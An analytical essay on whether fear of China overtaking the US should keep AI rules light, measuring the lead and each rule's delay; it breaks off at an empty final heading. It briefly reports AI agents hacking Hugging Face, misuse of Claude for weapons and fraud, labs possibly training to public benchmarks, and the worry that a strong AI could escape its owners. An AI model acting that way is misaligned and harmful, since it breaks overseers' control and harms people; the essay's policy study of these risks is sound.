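# Should the speed of AI development in democracies guide how AI is regulated?

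## The argument that regulation would let China win

Lawmakers in democracies who consider binding rules for advanced artificial intelligence soon hear the speed argument, which holds that rules should be light because obeying them takes time. If American or European companies must spend that time and their competitors elsewhere don't have to, the competitors may overtake them, and a dictatorship or a criminal group could end up with the most powerful AI in the world. This objection has little to do with whether the rules would work.

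In the United States, the competitor people have in mind is nearly always China. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to outrace it "in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, has warned that a country behind on AI will "fall behind everywhere". *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes both remarks and argues against them.

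### Who the argument is about

The argument concerns frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability at a given time. A few American firms build most of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. These firms and a handful of companies in other democracies are the democratic developers. They have a commercial interest in the outcome of the debate, as does Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips most of them depend on. Light rules save a company money, but rules can also benefit a company that already follows them by burdening its rivals more. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the industry has invoked China to seek export controls and military partnerships as well as reduced regulation.

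The Chinese side consists of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and the party-state that governs them. Several of these companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, the best of these are nearly as powerful as American models and cost users a fraction as much. Xi Jinping's government is spending heavily to make China self-sufficient in everything AI needs, from chips upwards. But the companies and the state are not a single actor. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese firms of distillation on a vast scale, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones. The agencies said only that the firms had potentially acted with the government's awareness. China called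 the accusations groundless, according to another Bloomberg story, carried by NDTV. A Shanghai lawyer quoted in that story thinks Chinese regulators may themselves crack down on firms' use of American models, for fear of leaking data.

Malicious actors outside any government, such as hackers, fraudsters and terrorists, use models that others have built, since few of them could afford to train a frontier model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that several actors had used its Claude models for weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud, according to Axadle Times. The speed argument does not apply well to these people, because a criminal who uses an American model gains whenever that model improves.

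### Four premises

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, put the argument in one sentence in September 2026. If Congress rushed to regulate AI, Johnson told CNN, "we will lose the race to China". For that to count against a rule, four things must be true:

1. Stakes: the lead, meaning how many months earlier one side reaches a given capability than the other, matters greatly.
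2. Delay: the proposed rule would slow the leader.
3. Overtaking: rivals would not slow down too, and would use the time to pass the leader.
4. Comparison: falling behind would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

They have to hold together, and for the same rule. It helps to write them as a single comparison. Let V be the loss a country would suffer if a rival overtook it, ΔP the amount by which a particular rule raises the chance of that happening, and H the expected harm the rule prevents. The speed argument defeats the rule if

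ΔP × V > H

and otherwise fails. The stakes premise is a claim about V. Delay and overtaking between them determine ΔP. Most of the political rhetoric is about V, and V may well be huge, but a huge V multiplied by a ΔP of almost nothing can still come out small. Suppose that falling behind China were ten times as bad as the accident some rule guards against. If the rule raised the chance of falling behind by one percentage point, it would still be worth having so long as it cut the chance of the accident by more than ten. The same arithmetic condemns a rule that prevents very little and uses up a real share of the lead.

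The argument can be stronger against one rule in a bill than against another. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), developers would face audits scaled to their revenue and resources, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An audit would slow a company a little, or perhaps not at all if the auditors worked while the model trained. A suspension would stop the company's development work, so the delay premise holds. But the secretary could order one only in response to such a risk, which is when the comparison premise is weakest.

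Testing rules add little to the cost of developing a model. Before GPT-6 existed, the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a set of dangerous-capability tests for it would cost OpenAI about $25 million, at most 0.1% of the $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training it. Tests could still delay a release, even if they are inexpensive. But anyone who makes the speed argument against a testing rule has to show how the rule would cause delays. Opponents of a moratorium on training don't have to show this, because a moratorium stops training directly.

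Whether regulation would let rivals overtake depends on whom it binds. A duty on American developers alone would leave Chinese firms free to continue. A duty on every model sold in the United States would also cover Chinese models sold there, and a verified treaty would bind both sides. Followers also learn from leaders. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched the method four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often speeds up the competitor. If they are right, slowing the leader would also slow the follower, though the race metaphor can't be used to estimate by how much.

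The stakes of falling behind China also depend on which rule is being considered. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long. A rule that delays the next frontier model hardly affects how many hospitals and factories use the current one, while a rule that makes hospitals wait for approval slows the use of current models but hardly delays the next one. Someone who thinks national strength comes from using AI widely should worry far more about the hospital rule, and someone who expects a single decisive breakthrough should worry more about the rule that delays frontier models.

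### From the pause letter to "Winning the Race"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics usually replied that an American agreement to pause could not bind Chinese laboratories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thought a pause made little sense then, but for a different reason. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so nobody had a good use for the extra time.

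President Biden settled for an executive order with basic safety reporting requirements. Donald Trump rescinded it on returning to office in January 2025 and told officials to change policies that might hold AI development back. In July 2025 the White House published its strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", compares it with the space race, and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. To win that race, it calls for American companies to be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". It directs the White House budget office to work with agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to steer AI-related federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. It also orders a review of investigations that the Federal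 Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, began under Biden.

The same document contains a good deal on safety. It acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood". It recommends government testing of models and a programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on controlling AI systems and on interpretability (finding out why a model produces the output it does). AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the plan as applying mainly to government rather than to the private sector. That is a fair description, since Washington would pay for safety research and developers would take on few new duties.

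In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes the belief behind this argument, calling it the "Regulation Sacrifice". This is the idea that dismantling safety oversight will deliver security through dominance in AI, and Abiri finds it among policymakers in many countries since 2022.

### September 2026

The argument was hardest to defend when leaders of the companies it was meant to protect asked to slow down. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. He gave two reasons. The first was that over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had hacked Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share code. The second was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that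 produces their more capable successors. Amodei believed this had already begun to speed up progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all backed him.

Trump answered the next day, a Sunday. "We can put guardrails," he said, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), but the United States was leading China and had to stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". But by Monday he had written that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), a story from NPR. Johnson, who had warned that Sunday about losing the race, accepted that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures".

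Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the starkest version of the case at an event on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay appeared: "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Bloomberg interpreted the remark as aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him on the premise that China would overtake the US: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." On 15 September, after the essay, he told a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". According to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he also warned the committee against regulatory capture, in which big companies shape the rules to shut smaller ones out. That objection does not depend on competition with China.

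The administration was divided. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, called Amodei's proposals "actually pretty sensible", according to The Business Times' *'Whoever wins AI wins'*. By 3 October Bessent was still complaining of "alarmism" but had granted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). The Associated Press noted that Trump gave no specifics about possible rules and Johnson no concrete steps for Congress. The Frontier Act had been before Congress since July, so Trump, Johnson and Bessent could have discussed how much delay a specific rule would cause. In these remarks they instead spoke of pausing or regulating in general, and none of them gave a figure for the delay.

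### Three positions

The strongest argument for keeping AI rules light to preserve speed starts with the danger of falling behind. In Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, a write-up of a formal debate, one team argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk, that moving first is the best deterrent, and that the country cannot wait for ideal legislation when the lead in AI could decide a contest between great powers. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, the commentator Pethokoukis (2026) asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the first powerful chatbot in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has explicitly compared the risks for military AI, saying that those of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is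 the match between what an AI system does and what people intend.

Opponents of strict regulation can also argue that rules do harm. A Lawfare essay that lists the speed argument among Washington's fallacies still grants that heavy-handed rules can make a fast-moving field rigid and entrench the leading companies. Existing law also gives companies reason to be careful. David Sacks, the investor who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei that a truly damaging cyberattack would expose them to massive product liability, and that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down without asking anyone's permission. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Amodei wants the companies to slow down together, and some forms of that coordination need government help to be legal.

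People who favour pacing accept more of the speed argument than their critics usually notice. Amodei agrees that an authoritarian lead would be dangerous and urges democracies to keep their own lead "as large as possible" by denying China advanced chips and stopping unauthorised distillation. But he would use part of that lead to improve safety. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. The size of the lead limits how much a country can slow down on its own and still stay in front. A country eight months ahead, for example, could not slow by a year without losing its lead.

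The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a more hesitant version of the argument. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, and slowing the riskiest work only if developers cross one. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. Amodei expresses no such doubt and, unlike them, has money at stake. Anthropic has already adopted some of the measures he wants governments to require of his competitors, and was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn.

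Those who want a halt think pacing concedes too much. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, called for a ban on self-improving AI on the day Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban "superintelligence", which they defined to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. The strongest reason for a halt is an objection to the stakes premise. If no one knows how to control such a system, the country that builds it first wins nothing, because the system will not obey that country. Bauschard makes the same objection to Amodei, arguing that an AI strong enough to make armies and factories irrelevant may also be strong enough to escape its owners.

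An American ban would still leave China free to build the banned technology. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, hoped for "mutual slowing" by the two countries, which would remove the premise that China would overtake the United States if each could check on the other. Amodei called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" in a second essay on 30 November, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Early signs from China were also poor. The state-run *Global Times* treated his first essay as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American hegemony, in a passage reproduced in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai told Bloomberg that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, Beijing would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export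 controls. Amodei relies on those controls to keep the American lead large, so a deal with China could mean giving up the lead that makes it possible to slow down without one.

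## How large the lead is and how it is measured

Analysts estimate America's lead over China in months from test scores and release dates, and the result depends heavily on how they combine the two. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten the best American models on a test of front-end coding. Until then, officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Within days, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated the gap in several ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), with results ranging from about six weeks to 11 months.

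### From scores to months

A model can lead at coding and trail at mathematics, and new models rarely sit the same tests as old ones, so analysts first need a single scale. Most careful estimates borrow item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is

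p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of a correct answer is one half. Analysts collect all the scores they can and estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index this way, adding a parameter for how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones.

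One way to measure the lead in time is to find when the leader first had a model as good as the follower's newest. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, scores 145.1 on Epoch's index. That is between the scores of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.0), released on 25 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 (146.8), released on 16 April 2025, which puts Moonshot roughly seven months behind.

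The score itself is uncertain, though. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking is about four points wide. The best score on the index rose by about 28 points in the 32 months from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, so four points represents nearly five months of progress. Any single comparison could be off by a couple of months in either direction, so an average over several years is more reliable.

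Epoch estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier over that period came from the United States. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months in autumn 2026, across dozens of tests. Kimi K3 was closer when it appeared. From Epoch's first test results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, which American models had reached 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier.

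### Looking back and looking ahead

These are all backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. A government considering a slowdown needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Suppose the leader is D points ahead and steadily gains a points a year while the follower gains b. The backward-looking gap is D/a years and the forward-looking gap is D/b years. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same rate, but if the leader improves faster, the forward-looking gap is longer.

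Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that raised alarm over its hacking ability in April 2026, has an estimated score of 161, five and a half points above Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot has been gaining 13.8 points a year, so it would need nearly five more months to close that gap. Kimi K3 came out three months after Mythos Preview, which makes the total lead about eight months. The line that scaling01 fitted to Moonshot's models gives a lead of 8.6 months, and the line for the best Chinese models as a group gives 11, with a range of roughly nine to 14.

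Chinese developers are more optimistic. Tang Jie, who founded the Beijing company Z.ai, said in June that it could match Fable 5, the model Anthropic released that month, before the first quarter of 2027. Such forecasts have a mixed record. In May 2025, Heim predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that China would probably match American models that year. But in Epoch's table for that December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 144.6. Using forecasts to measure the lead also means assuming that Chinese progress would continue at the same rate if American progress slowed, which is doubtful.

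### Why the tests disagree

scaling01's smallest figure, about a month and a half, comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking. Coding and agent tasks make up 58% of its weighting, and Kimi K3 is very good at those. It did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Because the index gives so much weight to Kimi K3's strengths, it places the model closer to the frontier than it otherwise would.

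Developers can also choose tests that suit them, or train on material that resembles the tests. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results had placed the model level with American ones about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the race, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw any results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

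Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared many models and found that Chinese ones were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese labs may be unintentionally training their models to do well on the public tests.

The gap also differs by subject, and hacking is one of the subjects that worries governments most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported two sets of trials. In one, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In the other, a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached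 between steps 28 and 29. The two institutes did not estimate the gap in months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* did so for GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai that was the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber tests.

It is hard to tell whether the lead is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But that is a difference in test scores, which bunch together once most models can pass a test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are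 Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to use one fixed set to track the gap over several years.

The lead measured by the Artificial Analysis index can change quickly. At the start of September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the leader, according to a study by Mozilla, an advocate of open models, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. American companies had released stronger models in between, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, which accounts for part of the 18-point gap.

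### Models that companies keep to themselves

Epoch dates a model from its public release, but the company may have been using it for months before that. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Counting from the announcement would put Kimi K2 Thinking more than ten months behind o3 instead of less than seven, though the announced version may have differed from the released one. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview, or some version of it, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch.

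Chinese companies seem to release their models sooner after building them than American companies do. For this reason, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven, for a total of nine. The two months are a personal estimate by a writer who argues that the United States has room to slow down, and nobody outside the companies can check it. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American companies could account for about a month.

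Governments can delay releases too. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching the model off for everybody. While the ban lasted, the investor David Sacks said that China had an open-weight model "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) also quotes his conclusion that the United States should not slow its companies down. But the ban had removed Anthropic's best model from the comparison. It lost Anthropic customers and made the lead look smaller, although the company still had the model.

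Any rule that makes developers test a model before they release it would narrow the gap between publicly released models by the length of the tests, even if research inside the company continued at full speed.

### An estimate from compute

The Institute for Progress estimated how long a lead America should have, given its advantage in compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. According to ChinaTalk's report of the estimate, the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months.

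The conversion is simple to derive. Suppose that capability depends only on compute, and that each side's compute grows by a factor of g every year. If the leader has R times as much as the follower, the follower will have the leader's present amount after t years, where g^t = R. Taking logarithms and converting to months gives

months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

With R = 16 and a lead of 13 months, g is about 13. (The matching 13s are a coincidence.) This factor has to include both more chips and better algorithms, which get more capability out of each chip, because companies do not buy 13 times as many chips every year.

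Because the lead depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months to the lead. A country would have to square its advantage in compute to double its lead. The Institute for Progress thinks distillation closes about half of the 13-month gap, which 80,000 Hours likens to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This comparison follows from the same rule, since four times as many chips is two doublings, or six and a half months.

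The formula cannot confirm the estimate, because g = 13 comes from the estimate itself. Other sources give different values. Astral Codex Ten treats ten times the compute as worth one to two years, which implies a g between about 3 and 10. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants a halt to frontier development. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, with a best guess of about 20.

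| Yearly growth factor g | Basis | Lead from 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | Astral Codex Ten, ten times the compute worth two years | 29 months |
| 10 | Astral Codex Ten, ten times the compute worth one year | 14 months |
| 13 | Institute for Progress | 13 months |
| 20 | MIRI, expected value | 11 months |
| 60 | MIRI, highest estimate | 8 months |

MIRI's values only roughly match the formula's terms. They omit growth in the follower's own compute, which would shorten the lead, and they probably include some copying from the leader, which the 13-month estimate is meant to exclude.

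The formula also assumes that both sides turn compute into capability equally well. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that Chinese labs publish innovations that American researchers recognise as real, and that distillation can't explain all their progress. ChinaTalk replies that these ideas spread to American labs too, and that labs with more compute can run more experiments. In any case, something other than compute must be helping the Chinese labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* found that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. By the formula, that difference alone should put them about 11 months behind.

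It is also unclear which ratio to use. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts American compute at five times China's but expects a lead of only three to six months, because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. The relevant measure is how much compute one project can gather. The United States would have a smaller lead with its compute split among five rival companies than with the same amount in one project, and the Chinese government could shrink the gap without adding chips by merging its companies' efforts.

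Finally, the formula assumes a constant ratio, but the ratio may change. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others, and rent most in foreign data centres. If they had to rely on Chinese chips and the ratio rose to 50, the formula would give a lead of about 18 months. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, expected China's compute shortage to last for the rest of the decade. More than half of the advanced chips from SMIC, China's main manufacturer, were defective, against about a tenth at Taiwan's TSMC. In autumn 2026 the American government tightened its rules on renting chips, and Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the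 lead could grow to nine months if limits on distillation also held.

Anthropic has said that stricter controls on chips and distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It stands to gain from both measures, since they would hold back cheaper competitors. The lower figure agrees with the formula, which gives a lead of 13 months if America has 16 times China's compute and there is no copying. America would need 169 times China's compute to reach 24 months through compute alone.

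### How far ahead is far enough

When Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, visited Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. She asked them how far ahead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer. Amodei's aim of a lead as large as possible sets no target either. Qian argues that if no lead is ever large enough, people can object to every rule indefinitely by saying "get ahead first".

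A lead is long enough for a particular rule if it exceeds the delay the rule causes, with some allowance for measurement error. If the lead is seven months, give or take three, there is plenty of room for a rule that causes a delay of a few weeks.

Qian doubts that a number would settle the matter. Chinese models have been behind on every general index, yet people keep announcing that China is winning. She thinks fear of losing leads them to pick out evidence that confirms the fear. They point to AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data) and its outputs (sales, open models and the spread of AI through the economy). She objects that they count China's plans as achievements and generalise from a few striking examples.

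Several well-known researchers have gone back to China, including Moonshot's chief executive. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. However, the Stanford index found that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States had dropped by 89% since 2017. That figure counts only new arrivals, so it is consistent with most researchers already in the country staying. A fall in arrivals could do real harm over a decade, but Qian is probably right that it would change little within the year or two a slowdown might last.

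China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that extra power cannot make up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory. Her other argument, that China has less electricity per person, is weak because a data centre draws on the grid's total supply. The Chinese government's access to huge amounts of data also helps less than it might seem to. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so labs in both countries start with much the same text. Specialised training after that first stage now matters more. Its share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, and Chinese labs still buy much of the specialised data it needs.

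The commercial evidence is mixed. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. But their open-weight models are popular. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, seven of the ten most used in August 2026 were Chinese. Companies that keep their models closed took 96% of the revenue there in mid-2025, before the strongest Chinese models appeared. Users of open models also still depend on American technology. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, and almost all the chips able to run it come from American firms, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

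The case for counting diffusion and manufacturing is stronger than the case for counting electricity or data. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House committee on China in April 2026, accepted that Chinese models were several months behind. But Beijing's programmes aim to put AI into factories, hospitals, drug discovery and government services, and measuring only frontier models doesn't show how well that is going. Astral Codex Ten, which thinks safety rules would barely reduce the American lead in models, also expects China's advantage to lie in applications and manufacturing. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Its low prices are also winning customers abroad, according to Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026).

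Some of this evidence is open to Qian's objection. A government programme sets a goal but doesn't show that factories use the technology, and a count of industrial robots includes many that run without any AI model. Widespread use also takes a lot of compute, since every factory and hospital that relies on a model needs chips to run it. Heim expected American and Chinese models to score about the same but still thought the United States would be ahead, because it had far more chips and could use AI on a much larger scale. The United States will keep that advantage only if its companies and public services adopt the technology, and a longer lead in frontier models does not make them do so.

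## How much time a rule costs

According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks has argued that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". If so, anyone who opposes a rule because it slows development should be able to estimate the delay. That delay can range from none to the whole time the rule is in force.

A rule can delay when a company builds a stronger model, or it can delay only the model's release to customers. Only the first kind of delay shortens the lead itself, because a company can use a model it has not released, and so can the government if the company shares it. A delayed release reduces the company's sales and makes the lead look shorter in public rankings.

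| Kind of rule | Delays release? | Delays capability? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No | No | Staff time |
| Testing and audits | Only if they finish after the model does | Barely | About three days, if they take 2% of compute |
| Government access before release | Only if it outlasts the company's own testing | No | Up to 30 days under the June 2026 order |
| Longer hold before release | Yes | Not directly | The length of the hold |
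| Limit on compute | Yes | Yes | About three and a quarter months for losing half |
| Limit on using AI for AI research | Yes | Yes | Grows as AI does more of the research |
| Training halt | Yes | Yes | Up to the length of the halt |

### Rules that delay release at most

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in 2027, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Both laws require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and the rules they set for their models' behaviour. Companies must also tell the government about dangerous incidents and may not punish employees who report violations. Lawyers and safety staff can do this work while a model trains, so it doesn't delay training or release.

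The same laws require companies to test whether a model could help someone hack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon. Testing uses engineers and compute that would otherwise go into the next model, which slows capability progress very slightly. It delays release only if the model is ready before the results are. A test may also reveal a danger that takes months to fix. Those months shouldn't count as a delay caused by the rule, since the alternative was to release a dangerous model.

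Every major American frontier developer already lets CAISI, the government's testing body, examine models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in doing so in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. Testing delays a release less when it overlaps with the company's own work before launch. For example, government testers could have spent 30 days on Mythos Preview during the six weeks when only Anthropic's employees had it, without delaying the launch. If they had started only when Anthropic was ready to launch, customers would have waited a month longer.

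Other proposals would let the government block a release. Amodei endorsed binding tests of this kind in June 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Nobody can work out in advance how long such a rule would delay releases, because that depends on how fast officials decide and how often they refuse.

The delay from a mandatory hold, which keeps a finished model off the market for a set period, is easier to estimate. A company that has to hold a model back for six months releases it six months late, but it can train the next one in the meantime. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count holds as pacing. Long holds could still slow capability gains indirectly, since companies pay for chips partly out of sales. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese companies. Chinese developers would also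 wait longer to learn from new American models.

### Rules that delay capability

A limit on compute delays capability directly, and the formula that turns a compute ratio into months gives an estimate of the delay. The ratio here is between the compute a developer would have had without the rule and what it has left. With the yearly growth factor g at the Institute for Progress's 13,

losing 2% of compute costs 12 × ln(1/0.98) / ln(13) ≈ 0.09 months, or about three days

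losing half of it costs 12 × ln(2) / ln(13) ≈ 3.2 months

A developer that permanently gives up 2% of its compute stays three days behind where it would have been, and the gap does not grow from year to year.

The value of g is uncertain. At the slowest proposed growth, about 3.2, losing 2% of its compute delays a company by six days, and losing half delays it by seven months. But slower growth also lengthens the lead in the same proportion, so the share of the lead lost stays the same. An American company with 16 times its rival's compute is four doublings ahead, and giving up half its compute loses one doubling, a quarter of the lead that compute provides. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would take away a chunk of the United States' lead but probably not all of it. In practice the loss is more than a quarter, because the actual lead is shorter than compute alone would produce.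 A delay of three and a quarter months is nearly half of a seven-month lead.

That estimate is probably too low for a cut that lasts several years. The formula assumes that a company with less compute keeps finding better training methods as quickly as before. According to Epoch AI, most of what AI companies spend on compute goes to experiments. A company that lost half its compute would therefore run fewer experiments, and its progress might slow every year.

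The delay from limits on using AI for AI research is harder to estimate. If AI makes research s times as fast, a developer that can't use it makes only 12/s months' worth of progress in a year compared with a rival that can, so it falls behind by 12 × (1 − 1/s) months. That is a little under three months for every year the limit lasts if AI makes research 1.3 times as fast, and six months if it doubles the speed. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. By September Amodei thought AI had already begun to speed up progress. A limit that seems acceptable when Congress passes it could therefore erase the whole lead two or three years later.

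A halt delays AI capability by up to a month for each month it lasts. The delay would be shorter if the halt covered only large training runs, because researchers could keep improving their methods and companies could keep installing chips. Capability would then jump when training resumed, making up some of the lost time, but safety researchers would find a sudden jump harder to handle than steady progress. The delay from an open-ended suspension, like the one the commerce secretary could order under the Frontier Act, is unknown until somebody decides when to lift it.

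### What current safety rules cost

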